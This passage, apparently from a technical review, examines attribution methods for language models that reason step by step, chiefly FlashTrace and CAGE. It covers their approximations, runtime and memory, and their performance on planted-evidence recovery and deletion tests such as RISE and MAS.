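The last step works because $v_j$ depends only on the source token. Suppose $v_j = (2, 1)$ and three target tokens attend to the source token with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying $v_j$ by each weight and adding the three vectors gives (1.6, 0.8), and so does multiplying $v_j$ once by the total weight, 0.8. So FlashTrace needs only one proximity calculation per source token for each head and layer, however long the span is. It divides the scores by the layer's total, including the share of the vectors that the layer carried over unchanged, and adds up the results over all heads and layers.

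Adding over layers is also a simplification. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* multiplies the tables of successive layers, so credit for an intermediate vector passes down to the input tokens that contributed to it. In Pan and colleagues' pseudocode, the credit stays at the position that supplied the vector. If the model has gathered the content of "Ann has 12 apples." in the vector at the full stop, the full stop gets the score. This does little harm if one adds up the scores by sentence, but it can make a map of single tokens hard to read.

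Moving $v_j$ outside the sum is exact, but scoring the merged target can change the result. For example, suppose a span has two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Source A contributes (3, 0) to the first and (−3, 0) to the second, and source B contributes (0, 1) to each. If the tokens are scored separately, A gets three quarters of the credit for each. If they are merged, the target is (0, 2) and A's two contributions cancel to (0, 0), so B gets all the credit.

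Pan and colleagues acknowledge that contributions with opposite meanings could cancel in this way. They say they did not see this harm their results, and they point to consistent gains across their experiments. Those gains offer some reassurance about average performance, but a cancellation in a single answer would hardly affect an average.

The first target also gives every answer token the same weight. If the answer is "The remaining apples are worth 14 dollars", the vector for "The" counts as much in the sum as the vector for "14". Pan and colleagues considered weighting the positions but found no general way to tell which tokens matter most. The released FlashTrace package lets users choose the span, so they can restrict the target to "14".

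### Passing the score back through the trace

The first round produces a share for every earlier token. Call the shares on the prompt $w_I^{(0)}$ and those on the trace $w_T^{(0)}$. The trace usually has most of the total, so FlashTrace makes a new target out of it, in which each reasoning token counts in proportion to the share it has just received:

$$Y^{(1)} = \sum_{t\in T} w_t^{(0)}\, y_t .$$

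FlashTrace applies the same multipliers to the attention weights before adding them up, so this round takes as little computation as the first. It produces new shares for the prompt, $w_I^{(1)}$, and for the trace, $w_T^{(1)}$, since reasoning tokens also depend on earlier reasoning. The trace's shares can serve as the weights for another hop.

These rounds need a common scale before one can add them. Multiplying all the weights in a target by 10 would multiply every proximity by 10 and leave the shares as they were, so the second round contains no trace of how much score the first had left to explain. FlashTrace restores that information with $\rho_k$, the fraction of the shares in round $k$ that landed on the trace. After $K$ hops, the final scores are

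$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \dots + \rho_0\rho_1\cdots\rho_{K-1}\, w_I^{(K)} .$$

This would be a path sum if merging made no difference, meaning that a merged target received the weighted average of the shares that its tokens would have received separately. Put the separate shares into two matrices, $B$ for the influence of prompt tokens on reasoning tokens and $C$ for the influence of reasoning tokens on one another. The factors $\rho_k$ then cancel, which leaves

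$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + w_T^{(0)}\big(I + C + \dots + C^{K-1}\big)B ,$$

with $I$ in the bracket standing for the identity matrix. The formula covers every path from the prompt to the answer with at most $K+1$ edges, while the full path sum in CAGE has no such limit.

In the worked example for CAGE, $\rho_0$ is 0.9, the score passed from the answer to the two reasoning steps. With $K = 1$, the formula gives the prompt sentences the same scores as one hop in CAGE, and the remaining 0.42 never reaches the prompt. Pan and colleagues use $K = 1$ in their main experiments because they found that further hops brought no improvement. With this setting, FlashTrace would rank p2 first, although the full path sum ranks p1 first.

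Even with unlimited hops, FlashTrace would not reproduce the path sum exactly, because proximity is not linear. Cancellation and differences in vector length both cause discrepancies. To see the effect of length, suppose one reasoning token receives 0.8 of the answer's trace score, and its vector, (1, 0), comes entirely from source A. A second token receives the other 0.2, and its vector, (0, 10), comes entirely from source B. A path sum would give A 0.8 of the credit and B 0.2. The merged target is (0.8, 2), so A has a proximity of 0.8 and B a proximity of 2, which makes their shares 0.29 and 0.71. B gets the larger share because its token has the longer vector, even though that token mattered less to the answer.

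How often this happens depends on how much vector lengths vary within a trace. Pan and colleagues also ran a slow version that scores every reasoning token separately, and its results on deletion tests were close to FlashTrace's. The approximation therefore seems to make the ranking only slightly worse on average, at least by that measure.

### Time and memory

Pan and colleagues timed the methods on a machine with five A800 GPUs and 400 GB of GPU memory in total. With a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace finished in under 20 seconds and IFR took more than 38 minutes. IFR spent roughly half a second per target token, so each pass is quick, but it has to make thousands of them. The prompt had only 100 tokens, so this was a test of long outputs, and the advertised speed-up of more than 130 times applies to those.

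The gap was much smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. With 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR took 12.7, and AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers, took 2.6. The gap was probably smaller because Pan and colleagues applied the other methods only to the answer, not to the trace, and a short answer requires few passes. FlashTrace saves little time for someone who wants only a single-pass attribution of a short answer.

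The abstract describes the running time as linear in the length of the text, and this is slightly generous. The detailed analysis in the paper gives a cost per layer proportional to

$$N\,(M + D),$$

where $N$ is the length of the whole text, $M$ the length of the target and $D$ the number of entries in a vector. Scoring every target token separately costs $N \times M \times D$. The term with $M$ comes from adding up the attention weights, and Pan and colleagues call it negligible because it involves single numbers and not vectors. It does not vanish, though. With a typical $D$ of 4,096, a 5,000-token target requires more of these small additions than it does operations on vector entries.

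Memory is a more practical constraint. FlashTrace uses the attention weights between all pairs of tokens at every layer, and storing them takes four times the memory when the text doubles in length. The algorithm can instead recompute each layer's weights when it reaches that layer and then discard them. Pan and colleagues measured both options on Qwen-3 4B, a fairly small model, with 2,048 tokens of context.

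| Attention weights | Time (seconds) | Peak GPU memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 1.98 | 35.43 |
| Recomputed | 2.81 | 13.43 |

Recomputing took 42% more time but 62% less memory, which makes the method practical on consumer graphics cards. The FlashTrace package offers recomputing as an option, and its developers have validated the package on Qwen2, Qwen3 and Llama models. FlashTrace needs the model's internal vectors, so it cannot explain a model that outsiders can use only through a company's interface. Context length probing does not need these vectors, but it is slower.

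### What the scores can get wrong

Pan and colleagues describe FlashTrace as using the flow of information between tokens to find the input tokens that inform a target span. This measures contribution, which can differ from causal effect. The proximity formula does not include the probability of the answer. In the model that has memorised the apple puzzle, attention heads could still copy information about the 12 apples into later vectors, and FlashTrace would then give the sentence about them a positive score. The negative blood culture could likewise score high for the answer "bacterial infection".

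The experiments with GPT-2 Small contain a milder case. Besides the heads already known from patching, Ferrando and Voita found several that took part in nearly every route. These heads contributed to the prediction but were not specific to it, since they were just as active for sentences with three different names, where there is no repeated name to rule out.

Contribution scores also have advantages. They credit both copies of a repeated fact if the model draws on both, unlike leave-one-out. IFR also needs no contrast to score a single prediction, whereas measured effects depend on the contrast one chooses. In another task from the same paper, the model had to continue phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had used a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads for comparing numbers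 stayed active with that contrast, because the second year still had to be later than 01, and became less important only when the contrast ended in 00.

Blurring is a problem even for someone who only wants to know about contribution. When many tokens each supply a little of the evidence, FlashTrace spreads the score thinly over all of them, and Pan and colleagues warn that key evidence can then fall outside the top-ranked tokens. For example, the answer to a question about a reviewer's overall opinion of a restaurant might depend on twenty lukewarm remarks. FlashTrace works best when the evidence is a small, well-separated set of tokens, such as the names in a HotpotQA question. For diffuse evidence, Pan and colleagues advise reading the scores as a rough indication of the region that mattered, and using the slower token-by-token version when precision is important.

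They also report that formatting and connecting tokens can score higher than their meaning warrants, because these tokens contribute to the vectors that produce the target. Ferrando and Voita had found similarly odd behaviour in Llama 2-7B. The first full stop in a text passed through most layers almost unchanged, and when processing later tokens, the model treated it like the special token that marks the start of a text. This happened even with the full stop in "St. Thomas", which does not end a sentence. Ferrando and Voita did not test how this affects attribution scores, but a high score on such a token would probably reflect how the model uses that position rather than what the token means in the text.

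## Tests with planted evidence: do the methods find the inputs known to matter?

We can only check an attribution score if we know which inputs the answer depended on, and we don't know this for ordinary text. In a planted-evidence test, an experimenter therefore writes a few facts that the answer requires, hides them among distractors, and keeps only the prompts that the model answers correctly. A good method should give the planted facts its highest scores. In the apple problem, the brother's age is a distractor, so a method fails if it ranks the age above "Ann has 12 apples".

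The experimenter discards wrong answers because a model that answered wrongly may not have used the planted facts, so a low attribution score for those facts could be accurate. Pan and colleagues filter their prompts for this reason.

### One example that settles the rule

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, applied this design before long reasoning traces were common. In their main experiments, a model saw ten input–output pairs and had to complete an eleventh. Nine of the pairs fitted two rules. For example, "aa" became "aaaa" and "hh" became "hhhh", which could mean adding two letters or doubling the letters. Only the remaining pair showed which rule applied. If "vvv" became "vvvvv", the rule was to add two. An attribution method should rank this deciding pair first, or at least in the top two, since the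 model has to compare it with some other pair. Random guessing would rank it first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

The models answered without writing out any reasoning. Leave-one-out generally did best, which Ye and colleagues call "somewhat obvious" because their tasks depend on the deciding pair. The size of the gradient often beat integrated gradients, a more elaborate method. On three of the six tasks, no method did well.

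Ye and colleagues then added reasoning in a smaller test, where an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B solved a numerical form of the add-or-double puzzle step by step. They attributed only the final answer and ignored the scores on the reasoning when they ranked the ten pairs.

| Base method | Score on the reasoning | Deciding pair first | Deciding pair in top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 82.1% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
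| Gradient size | 35.4% | 12.4% | 37.6% |
| Gradient times input | 23.0% | 14.9% | 29.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.9% | 8.9% | 22.7% |

All four methods did worse than they had without reasoning, and leave-one-out fell to about the level of guessing. Leave-one-out had ranked the deciding pair first 92.2% of the time on the letter version of the puzzle, with the much smaller Gemma-2-2B and no reasoning. The model and the format both changed between these tests, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. But a measure of direct effect would be expected to do worse once the reasoning states the rule.

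Absorption and bad ranking are separate problems. Gradient times input put less than a quarter of its score on the reasoning but ranked the deciding pair first only 14.9% of the time. The reasoning's share also depends on how token scores are combined. When Ye and colleagues scored each passage by its highest-scoring token instead of the sum of its tokens, the reasoning's share under integrated gradients fell from 42.9% to 7.5%. A sum favours long passages, and the reasoning is usually longer than any one pair.

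### Absorption measured on one prompt

Pan and colleagues measured absorption in a pilot study with Qwen-3 8B. They used a variable-tracking task from RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-text problems. Each problem assigns a value to one variable, sets a second equal to the first, a third equal to the second, and so on, with irrelevant text between these statements. The model solved the task both directly and after writing out its reasoning.

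As the trace grew longer, its share of the attribution score rose from about 80% to over 90%. Pan and colleagues also measured how much of the planted text a method ranked among the top 10% of prompt tokens. The figure was only 26% when the model answered directly, and it fell below 10% when the model reasoned first. A random ranking would average 10%, so with a trace the method picked out the planted text no better than chance.

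The pilot used only one example, according to an appendix, so its figures illustrate absorption but give little evidence of its usual size. The paper is also inconsistent about the method. It is AttnLRP in the main text, but in the appendix the baseline for the second measurement is perturbation, meaning leave-one-out. If the rise in the trace's share came from AttnLRP and the fall in recovery came from leave-one-out, the rise cannot explain the fall.

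Pan and colleagues explain the fall in recovery by the trace's growing share of the attribution score. Even with a single method, a larger share for the trace would not by itself lower recovery, because the ranking leaves out everything the model wrote. Suppose the trace takes 90% of the score, and the prompt sentences divide the remaining 10% in the same proportions as before. The ranking of the prompt tokens would be unchanged, and so would recovery. For recovery to fall, the order within the prompt must also have changed.

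### Recovery rate on longer lists of prompts

The main experiments use the same measure, which Pan and colleagues call the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{|S_{\text{top}} \cap S_{\text{planted}}|}{|S_{\text{planted}}|} .$$

Here $S_{\text{planted}}$ is the set of planted tokens, and $S_{\text{top}}$ is the 10% of prompt tokens with the highest scores. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, $S_{\text{top}}$ contains 102 tokens. If 60 tokens are planted and 45 of them are in $S_{\text{top}}$, the recovery rate is 0.75. Planted text that takes up more than a tenth of the prompt cannot all fit in $S_{\text{top}}$, so with 204 planted tokens, even a perfect method would have a recovery rate of only 0.5.

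Pan and colleagues used three kinds of task, all with 1,024-token prompts. The first was retrieval, in which they inserted sentences of the form "The special magic number for X is Y" into essays by Paul Graham, and the model had to report the numbers. Some versions asked about several keys (the X in these sentences), while others gave one key several numbers. The second was variable tracking, where each statement that links two variables is called a binding. The third was HotpotQA, where the paragraphs that support the answer count as planted and the others are distractors. Each test had 100 prompts that the model answered correctly, except HotpotQA, which had 66.

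| Task | FlashTrace | IFR | AttnLRP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 2 keys | 0.483 | 0.471 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| Retrieval, 4 keys | 0.413 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 0.090 |
| Retrieval, 8 keys | 0.075 | 0.012 | 0.076 | 0.010 |
| Retrieval, 1 key with 2 numbers | 0.556 | 0.575 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Retrieval, 1 key with 8 numbers | 0.204 | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.080 |
| Tracking, 3 chains of 2 bindings | 0.698 | 0.136 | 0.212 | 0.060 |
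| Tracking, 1 chain of 4 bindings | 0.755 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 0.027 |
| Tracking, 1 chain of 10 bindings | 0.514 | 0.155 | 0.173 | 0.011 |
| HotpotQA | 0.384 | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.329 |

FlashTrace and IFR are the most useful methods to compare because both score contributions with the same proximity formula. They perform about equally on the easiest retrieval tasks, but on the chain of four bindings FlashTrace recovers three times as much as IFR. Iterated attribution ought to help most on that chain. A model can copy a magic number straight from the prompt into its answer, but a binding in the middle of a chain matters mainly through the reasoning that follows it.

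The gap of 0.5 in variable tracking is unlikely to be due to chance. A recovery rate lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 100 prompts can't be much above 0.05. The difference of 0.012 on two keys could easily be noise. The HotpotQA gap of 0.116 falls between these cases, with a standard error of at most about 0.06 for each method.

The extra hop may not explain all of FlashTrace's improvement over IFR. FlashTrace, unlike IFR, also merges the answer into a single target, and the choice of target can greatly affect recovery. When Pan and colleagues attributed only the last token of the output on HotpotQA, recovery fell from 0.384 to 0.161, well below IFR's figure.

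With eight keys, every method's recovery falls below the 0.10 expected from a random ranking. The limited number of places in the top 10% cannot explain this, because a perfect method could still reach 0.64 if each of the eight planted sentences had 20 tokens. One possible reason is that the question has to name all eight keys. The model needs those words, but they don't count as planted, so a method that scores them highly has fewer places left in the top 10% for planted tokens. Recovery is higher when the eight numbers belong to one key, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The low recovery with eight keys contradicts Pan and colleagues' description of FlashTrace as "consistently identifying the ground-truth tokens".

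On HotpotQA, leave-one-out and context length probing (0.335) both do better than IFR. Scoring by sentence may have helped them. To save computation, Pan and colleagues removed whole sentences when they ran these two methods, then gave every token in a sentence the same score. HotpotQA treats all the tokens in a supporting paragraph as evidence, including words such as "the" and "of". A method that scores tokens individually and gives its highest scores to the important names will miss many of these tokens. The supporting paragraphs may also fill more than a tenth of such a short prompt, which would make a perfect score impossible.

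The recovery experiments vary the number of planted facts but keep the prompt at 1,024 tokens, which is only a page or two of text. They therefore cannot support the claim by Pan and colleagues that other methods get worse as the context grows while FlashTrace keeps its lead. Pan and colleagues present FlashTrace as a method for long contexts and did test HotpotQA prompts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but they reported only deletion scores for them.

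### Attribution coverage on word problems

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems of at least three sentences. They inserted the distractor "Unrelated sentence." among the original sentences and attributed the last sentence of the model's response, which contains the answer. They counted all the original sentences as needed.

Their measure is called attribution coverage. If a problem has $k$ needed sentences, an equal split would give each one a share of $1/k$. Let $r_j$ be the share of the prompt's total score that a method gives to needed sentence $j$. The method has covered that sentence if

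$$\frac{1}{2k} \le r_j \le \frac{3}{2k},$$

and attribution coverage is the fraction of needed sentences that pass. For three sentences, the permitted range is about 0.17 to 0.5. Shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would give a coverage of two thirds, because the first sentence has too much.

CAGE beat single-pass attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons across five base methods and four models. The table gives each base method's average over the models.

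| Base method | Single pass | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.230 | 0.431 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 | 0.451 |
| Context length probing | 0.411 | 0.472 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Integrated gradients times attention | 0.356 | 0.388 |

Walker and Ewetz report an average improvement of 40%. Most of it comes from leave-one-out and ReAGent, which improve by 87% on average, against 6% for the two gradient methods. The three losses were 0.009 or less, and some of the gradient methods' wins were just as small, such as a rise from 0.148 to 0.153 on Llama 3 8B. With 250 examples for these methods and scores that vary widely between examples, we can conclude very little from differences this small.

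The choice of base method can matter as much as the tracing. On Qwen 3 8B, single-pass integrated gradients scored 0.582 and CAGE with leave-one-out scored 0.425. On Llama 3 8B, CAGE with leave-one-out scored higher, at 0.437 compared with 0.160 for single-pass integrated gradients.

In Walker and Ewetz's version, context length probing differs from leave-one-out only in how it measures the change in the output. This difference raised single-pass coverage from 0.230 to 0.411, nearly as large a gain as CAGE gave leave-one-out. A likely reason is that the trace keeps the original answer almost certain, while small shifts in the probabilities of other tokens might still show which sentence mattered. Only context length probing records those shifts.

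It is reasonable to expect equal shares among the numbers needed to solve an arithmetic problem. Removing any of them and letting the model reason again would ruin the answer, so their total effects should be similar. But the original sentences are not always needed. In the apple problem, the equal share for each of the five sentences is 0.2 and the permitted range is 0.1 to 0.3, so a method that correctly gave the brother's age a score of zero could cover at most four of the five. The argument for equal shares is also weaker for a sentence that only sets the scene, or for a number that the model could guess.

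A more serious problem is that an uninformative method can get a perfect score. In Walker and Ewetz's example word problem, needed sentences and distractors alternate. If there are three needed sentences with two distractors between them, and a method scores all five equally, each needed sentence gets 0.2. That is inside the permitted range, so the coverage is 1. The same happens whenever there are no more distractors than needed sentences. The highest average for any method and model in the experiment was 0.635.

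Attribution coverage is therefore higher when scores are spread evenly, whether or not they separate needed sentences from distractors. Part of CAGE's gain could come from this, because it averages scores along paths, which tends to even them out. Coverage also doesn't depend on the order in which a method ranks sentences. In the worked example for CAGE, single-pass attribution and the full path sum rank the three prompt sentences in opposite orders. If all three are needed, both methods have a coverage of 1 once each method's scores on the prompt add up to 1.

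### Whether the model used the planted evidence

Experimenters who plant evidence know which facts they meant the model to use. A correct answer makes it more likely that the model used those facts, but it may have reached the answer another way.

Ye and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they removed the deciding pair from the prompts for Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the rule was either to pick the letter in a certain position or to pick the odd one out. Without the deciding pair, the model followed the position rule. It was right 98% of the time when that was the correct rule and 0.5% of the time when it wasn't. Each rule was correct for half the prompts, so the deciding pair made almost no difference to the answer in about half of them.

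Leave-one-out ranked the deciding pair first in 56% of the prompts for this task. Ye and colleagues treat the misses as a limitation of attribution, since the scores cannot reveal the default rule. For these prompts, though, the model would have given the same answer without the deciding pair, so a low score on that pair is faithful to the model, even though the test counts it as a mistake. The letter version of the add-or-double puzzle supports this reading, since the model had a much weaker default there and leave-one-out ranked the deciding pair first 92.2% of the time. But default rules can't explain every miss, because leave-one-out succeeded only 51.1% of the time on another task where the model also had a fairly weak default.

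The tasks in Pan and colleagues' experiments differ in how easily a model could answer without using the planted evidence. The magic numbers are arbitrary, so the model has to read them in the prompt. HotpotQA asks about real people and works, and the model may remember some of the answers from training. In variable tracking with a single chain, the model might answer correctly by collecting every variable in the text, or by finding the only value, without following the bindings one by one. Using three chains makes these shortcuts much harder, and FlashTrace kept its large lead in that version.

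A method might also find planted text for a superficial reason. Ye and colleagues included a baseline that picked the pair whose spelling was closest to the final question and its answer, and it was "somewhat strong". In the retrieval tasks, the planted sentences contain the same keys as the question, so searching the prompt for those keys would find them. Pan and colleagues did not include a word search in their comparison, so it does not show how much of the recovery requires information about the model.

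If high scores on the planted evidence meant that the model had used it properly, they would be less common when the model answers wrongly. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, compared right and wrong answers in a small diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. The prompts listed invented facts of the form "every yerpus is a shumpus", and the model had to decide which of two categories a named individual belonged to. One chain of facts led to the correct category, and the other facts were distractors.

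Aswal and Hudelot extended integrated gradients to this kind of model and measured how much of the positive score fell on the correct chain, minus the amount expected if the score were spread evenly over all the facts. The result was 0.150 for 286 right answers and 0.138 for 69 wrong ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. They excluded 145 outputs in which the model named the wrong individual or a category that was not an option.

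Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model located the right facts even when it answered wrongly, and that its errors came from how it used them. But some of the result may come from matching words, because the scores rose along the correct chain and peaked at its last fact, which also contains the name of the correct category. The sample of wrong answers is also small enough to hide a modest difference, and the study used only one model, with 355 million parameters. Deleting facts from the chain and checking whether the model's choice changed could help separate the two explanations, but Aswal and Hudelot did not run this test.

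## Deletion tests: does removing high-scoring inputs change what the model predicts?

A deletion test can check attribution scores even when nobody knows in advance which inputs matter. The experimenter removes parts of the prompt, from highest score to lowest, and records the probability of the model's original output after each removal. If the scores are faithful, this probability should fall quickly.

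*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed this version of the test for image classifiers. Researchers had often graded an explanation by how well it matched a hand-drawn outline of the object. But a classifier might recognise a car partly by the road under it, and an explanation that correctly highlighted the road would then score worse. In a deletion test, that explanation scores better, because removing the road changes the prediction. Planted-evidence tests have the same weakness as outlines, since a person decides what counts as evidence in both.

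### RISE and MAS

RISE was originally the name of an attribution method, but later papers also use it for the deletion score. If $f_k$ is the probability of the original output after $k$ of $N$ removals, then

$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_k ,$$

and lower is better. Suppose a prompt has four sentences, and removing them in one method's order leaves probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. That method's RISE is 0.20. If another method's order leaves 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its RISE is 0.425. The first method is better because it started with a sentence that the output depended on heavily.

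RISE also depends on the model and the prompt. If the model has memorised the apple puzzle and prints "14" whatever the prompt contains, every method, even a perfectly faithful one, gets a RISE near 1. Scores are therefore comparable only between methods tested on the same model and prompts.

Another limitation is that RISE uses only the order of the scores and ignores their sizes. Adding the same constant to every score would not change it. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), by Walker, Simon and colleagues, therefore introduced MAS, or magnitude aligned scoring. Let $c_k$ be the share of the total attribution score that belonged to the first $k$ items removed. For deletion,

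$$\text{MAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} f_k + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} \big|\, f_k - (1 - c_k)\,\big| .$$

The second term is a penalty for any mismatch between the remaining probability and the remaining score. If a method gives a sentence 60% of the score, removing that sentence should take away about 60% of the probability. (The full procedure also rescales the probabilities to run from 0 to 1, which the examples here leave out.)

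Two methods that rank the four sentences in the same order can have different MAS values. Both methods below leave probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so both have a RISE of 0.20.

| Shares of the score | Score remaining after each removal | Penalty | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 |

The formula for MAS in the appendix of Pan and colleagues has $c_k$ where the original has $1 - c_k$. The printed formula would give the two methods in the table scores of 0.825 and 0.75, so the method with the worse match would get the better score. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Pan and colleagues report values as low as 0.106, and the printed formula can't give a MAS below one half. The test deletes the highest-scoring inputs first, so $c_k$ averages at least one half, and $f_k + |f_k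 - c_k|$ is never less than $c_k$.

In tests on images, Walker and colleagues found MAS four times as sensitive to changes in the scores as existing measures, and twice as consistent in how it ranked methods. In their main example, they compared two explanations of a photograph of a warplane by adding pixels to a blurred image, the reverse of deletion. A version of integrated gradients scored better on the older measure, while guided backpropagation, whose map was sharper, scored better on MAS. They present this as the expected result. But guided backpropagation is one of the methods that Sixt and colleagues found to be largely unaffected by random weights in a network's last layers, so the sharper map may not have been the more faithful one.

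### FlashTrace against other methods

Pan and colleagues ran deletion tests on 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset, 100 questions from MoreHopQA, and the 66 HotpotQA prompts from their recovery experiment. MoreHopQA adds a further step to questions that already combine two facts, for example by asking for the date one week after someone's birthday. They replaced the prompt's tokens 5% at a time with a neutral token such as padding, so each test took 20 runs of the model.

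The table shows the results for Qwen-3 8B. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | MATH RISE | MATH MAS | MoreHopQA RISE | MoreHopQA MAS | HotpotQA RISE | HotpotQA MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 0.348 | 0.446 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.033 | 0.128 |
| IFR | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.146 | 0.228 | 0.074 | 0.166 |
| Context length probing | 0.362 | 0.491 | 0.249 | 0.348 | 0.101 | 0.190 |
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.524 | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.155 | 0.249 |
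| Leave-one-out | 0.380 | 0.520 | 0.249 | 0.347 | 0.133 | 0.220 |
| ReAGent | 0.388 | 0.536 | 0.265 | 0.368 | 0.145 | 0.235 |

FlashTrace has the best score in every column, but its lead over IFR in RISE on MATH is only 0.006. Pan and colleagues give no standard errors. In a similar test by Walker and Ewetz with the same model on MoreHopQA, RISE had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.15 between examples, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.01 for an average over 100 examples. Testing the methods on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.006 is still weak evidence that FlashTrace is better than IFR here. All six methods score similarly on MATH, perhaps because these problems are short and most of their words matter, so the order of deletion makes little difference.

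FlashTrace's lead was larger with Llama 3.1 8B. On MATH, its RISE was 0.391, compared with 0.435 for IFR and 0.473 for AttnLRP. Averaged over the synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks, RISE was 0.171 for FlashTrace, 0.206 for IFR and 0.398 for AttnLRP.

Pan and colleagues also ran longer HotpotQA prompts and kept the questions that the model had answered wrongly. A deletion test doesn't need a correct answer, since it only measures what the model's output depended on.

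| Prompt length | Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | FlashTrace | 0.036 | 0.118 |
| 2,048 tokens | IFR | 0.059 | 0.139 |
| 2,048 tokens | AttnLRP | 0.383 | 0.544 |
| 4,096 tokens | FlashTrace | 0.025 | 0.106 |
| 4,096 tokens | IFR | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| 4,096 tokens | AttnLRP | 0.232 | 0.291 |

FlashTrace kept its lead, so the filter cannot fully explain that lead. Pan and colleagues also say that FlashTrace's faithfulness improves with longer contexts, but IFR and AttnLRP improved too, so the more likely reason is that the test gets easier. Each step removes 5% of the prompt, about 102 tokens at the shorter length and 205 at the longer one. If the extra text is all distractors, the amount of evidence stays the same, and the first step can remove more of that evidence.

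### Where recovery and deletion disagree

Deletion tests and planted-evidence tests sometimes rank methods differently. For the chain of four variable bindings, FlashTrace recovered three times as much of the planted text as IFR but did slightly worse on both deletion scores.

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, IFR | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, IFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, 1 chain of 4 bindings | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.166 | 0.148 |
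| Tracking, 1 chain of 6 bindings | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| Tracking, 1 chain of 10 bindings | 0.143 | 0.153 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Tracking, 3 chains of 2 bindings | 0.132 | 0.161 | 0.187 | 0.231 |
| Retrieval, 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.163 | 0.140 |
| Retrieval, 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.194 | 0.177 |

Pan and colleagues report 11 such comparisons, including HotpotQA. FlashTrace has the better RISE in nine and ties in one, but IFR has the better MAS in six. The differences in RISE are mostly tiny. In a 20-step test, RISE increases by 0.05 if the output stays fully probable for one extra step, so the 0.008 gap on the chain of four equals about a sixth of a step.

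Pan and colleagues don't discuss the disagreement, so any explanation is an inference. Finding the whole chain may do little to improve a deletion score. If the output needs all four bindings, removing any one can make it improbable, and removing the other three then makes little difference. A method that finds one binding quickly can therefore get almost the same RISE as one that finds all four, despite a much lower recovery rate. Research on images fits this explanation. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) observes that the first removals largely determine a deletion score, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that methods that pick out important regions sharply tend to score better.

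MAS can give a method a worse score for finding the whole chain. Suppose the output becomes impossible as soon as one of the four bindings is missing. One method gives all its attribution to a single binding, so the remaining attribution and the probability both fall to zero at the first removal, and its MAS is 0. Another method gives each binding a quarter of the attribution. The probability is zero after the first removal, but three quarters of the attribution remains, falling to a half and then a quarter with the next two removals, which makes the MAS 0.375. The second method describes the chain better but gets the worse score. Attribution coverage, Walker and Ewetz's measure for word problems, would give the equal split the better score.

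Recovery counts every token in a planted statement, but masking just one, such as the value or a variable's name, can make the whole statement useless. IFR could therefore miss three quarters of the planted tokens, and masking the ones it found could still break every binding.

Finally, the output may depend on text that wasn't planted, such as the question or the instructions. This would help explain another odd result on the chain of four. AttnLRP recovered almost as much planted text as IFR, but its RISE was 0.324, more than three times IFR's. IFR may have given high scores to other parts of the prompt that the output needed. Pan and colleagues could check this by deleting only text outside the question and instructions.

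The near tie in deletion scores is therefore weak evidence against FlashTrace's better recovery. Recovery is the more relevant measure for someone who wants every contract clause behind a decision, provided the model used the planted text. But on the single chains, the deletion scores don't support the broader claim that FlashTrace ranks influential inputs better than IFR does.

### Learning scores from random removals

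Some attribution methods use removals to compute their scores. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes a random selection of sources, half of them on average, and records the probability of the original output. A source can be a sentence or a single token. After repeating this with other random selections, ContextCite fits a linear model that predicts the output's log-odds, which suit a linear model better than plain probabilities, from which sources were present. Each source's coefficient is its attribution score. The fit uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, so ContextCite can work with fewer removals than there are sources, as long as the output depends on only a few of them.

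Random removals help with repeated information, which leave-one-out underrates. If a document gives a date twice, each mention is the only one present in about a quarter of ContextCite's samples, and both are missing in about another quarter. If the answer has probability 1 with at least one mention and 0 with neither, a plain linear fit to the probabilities gives each mention a coefficient of 0.5. But two facts that are both necessary would also get 0.5 each, so these coefficients don't show whether either input is enough or both are needed.

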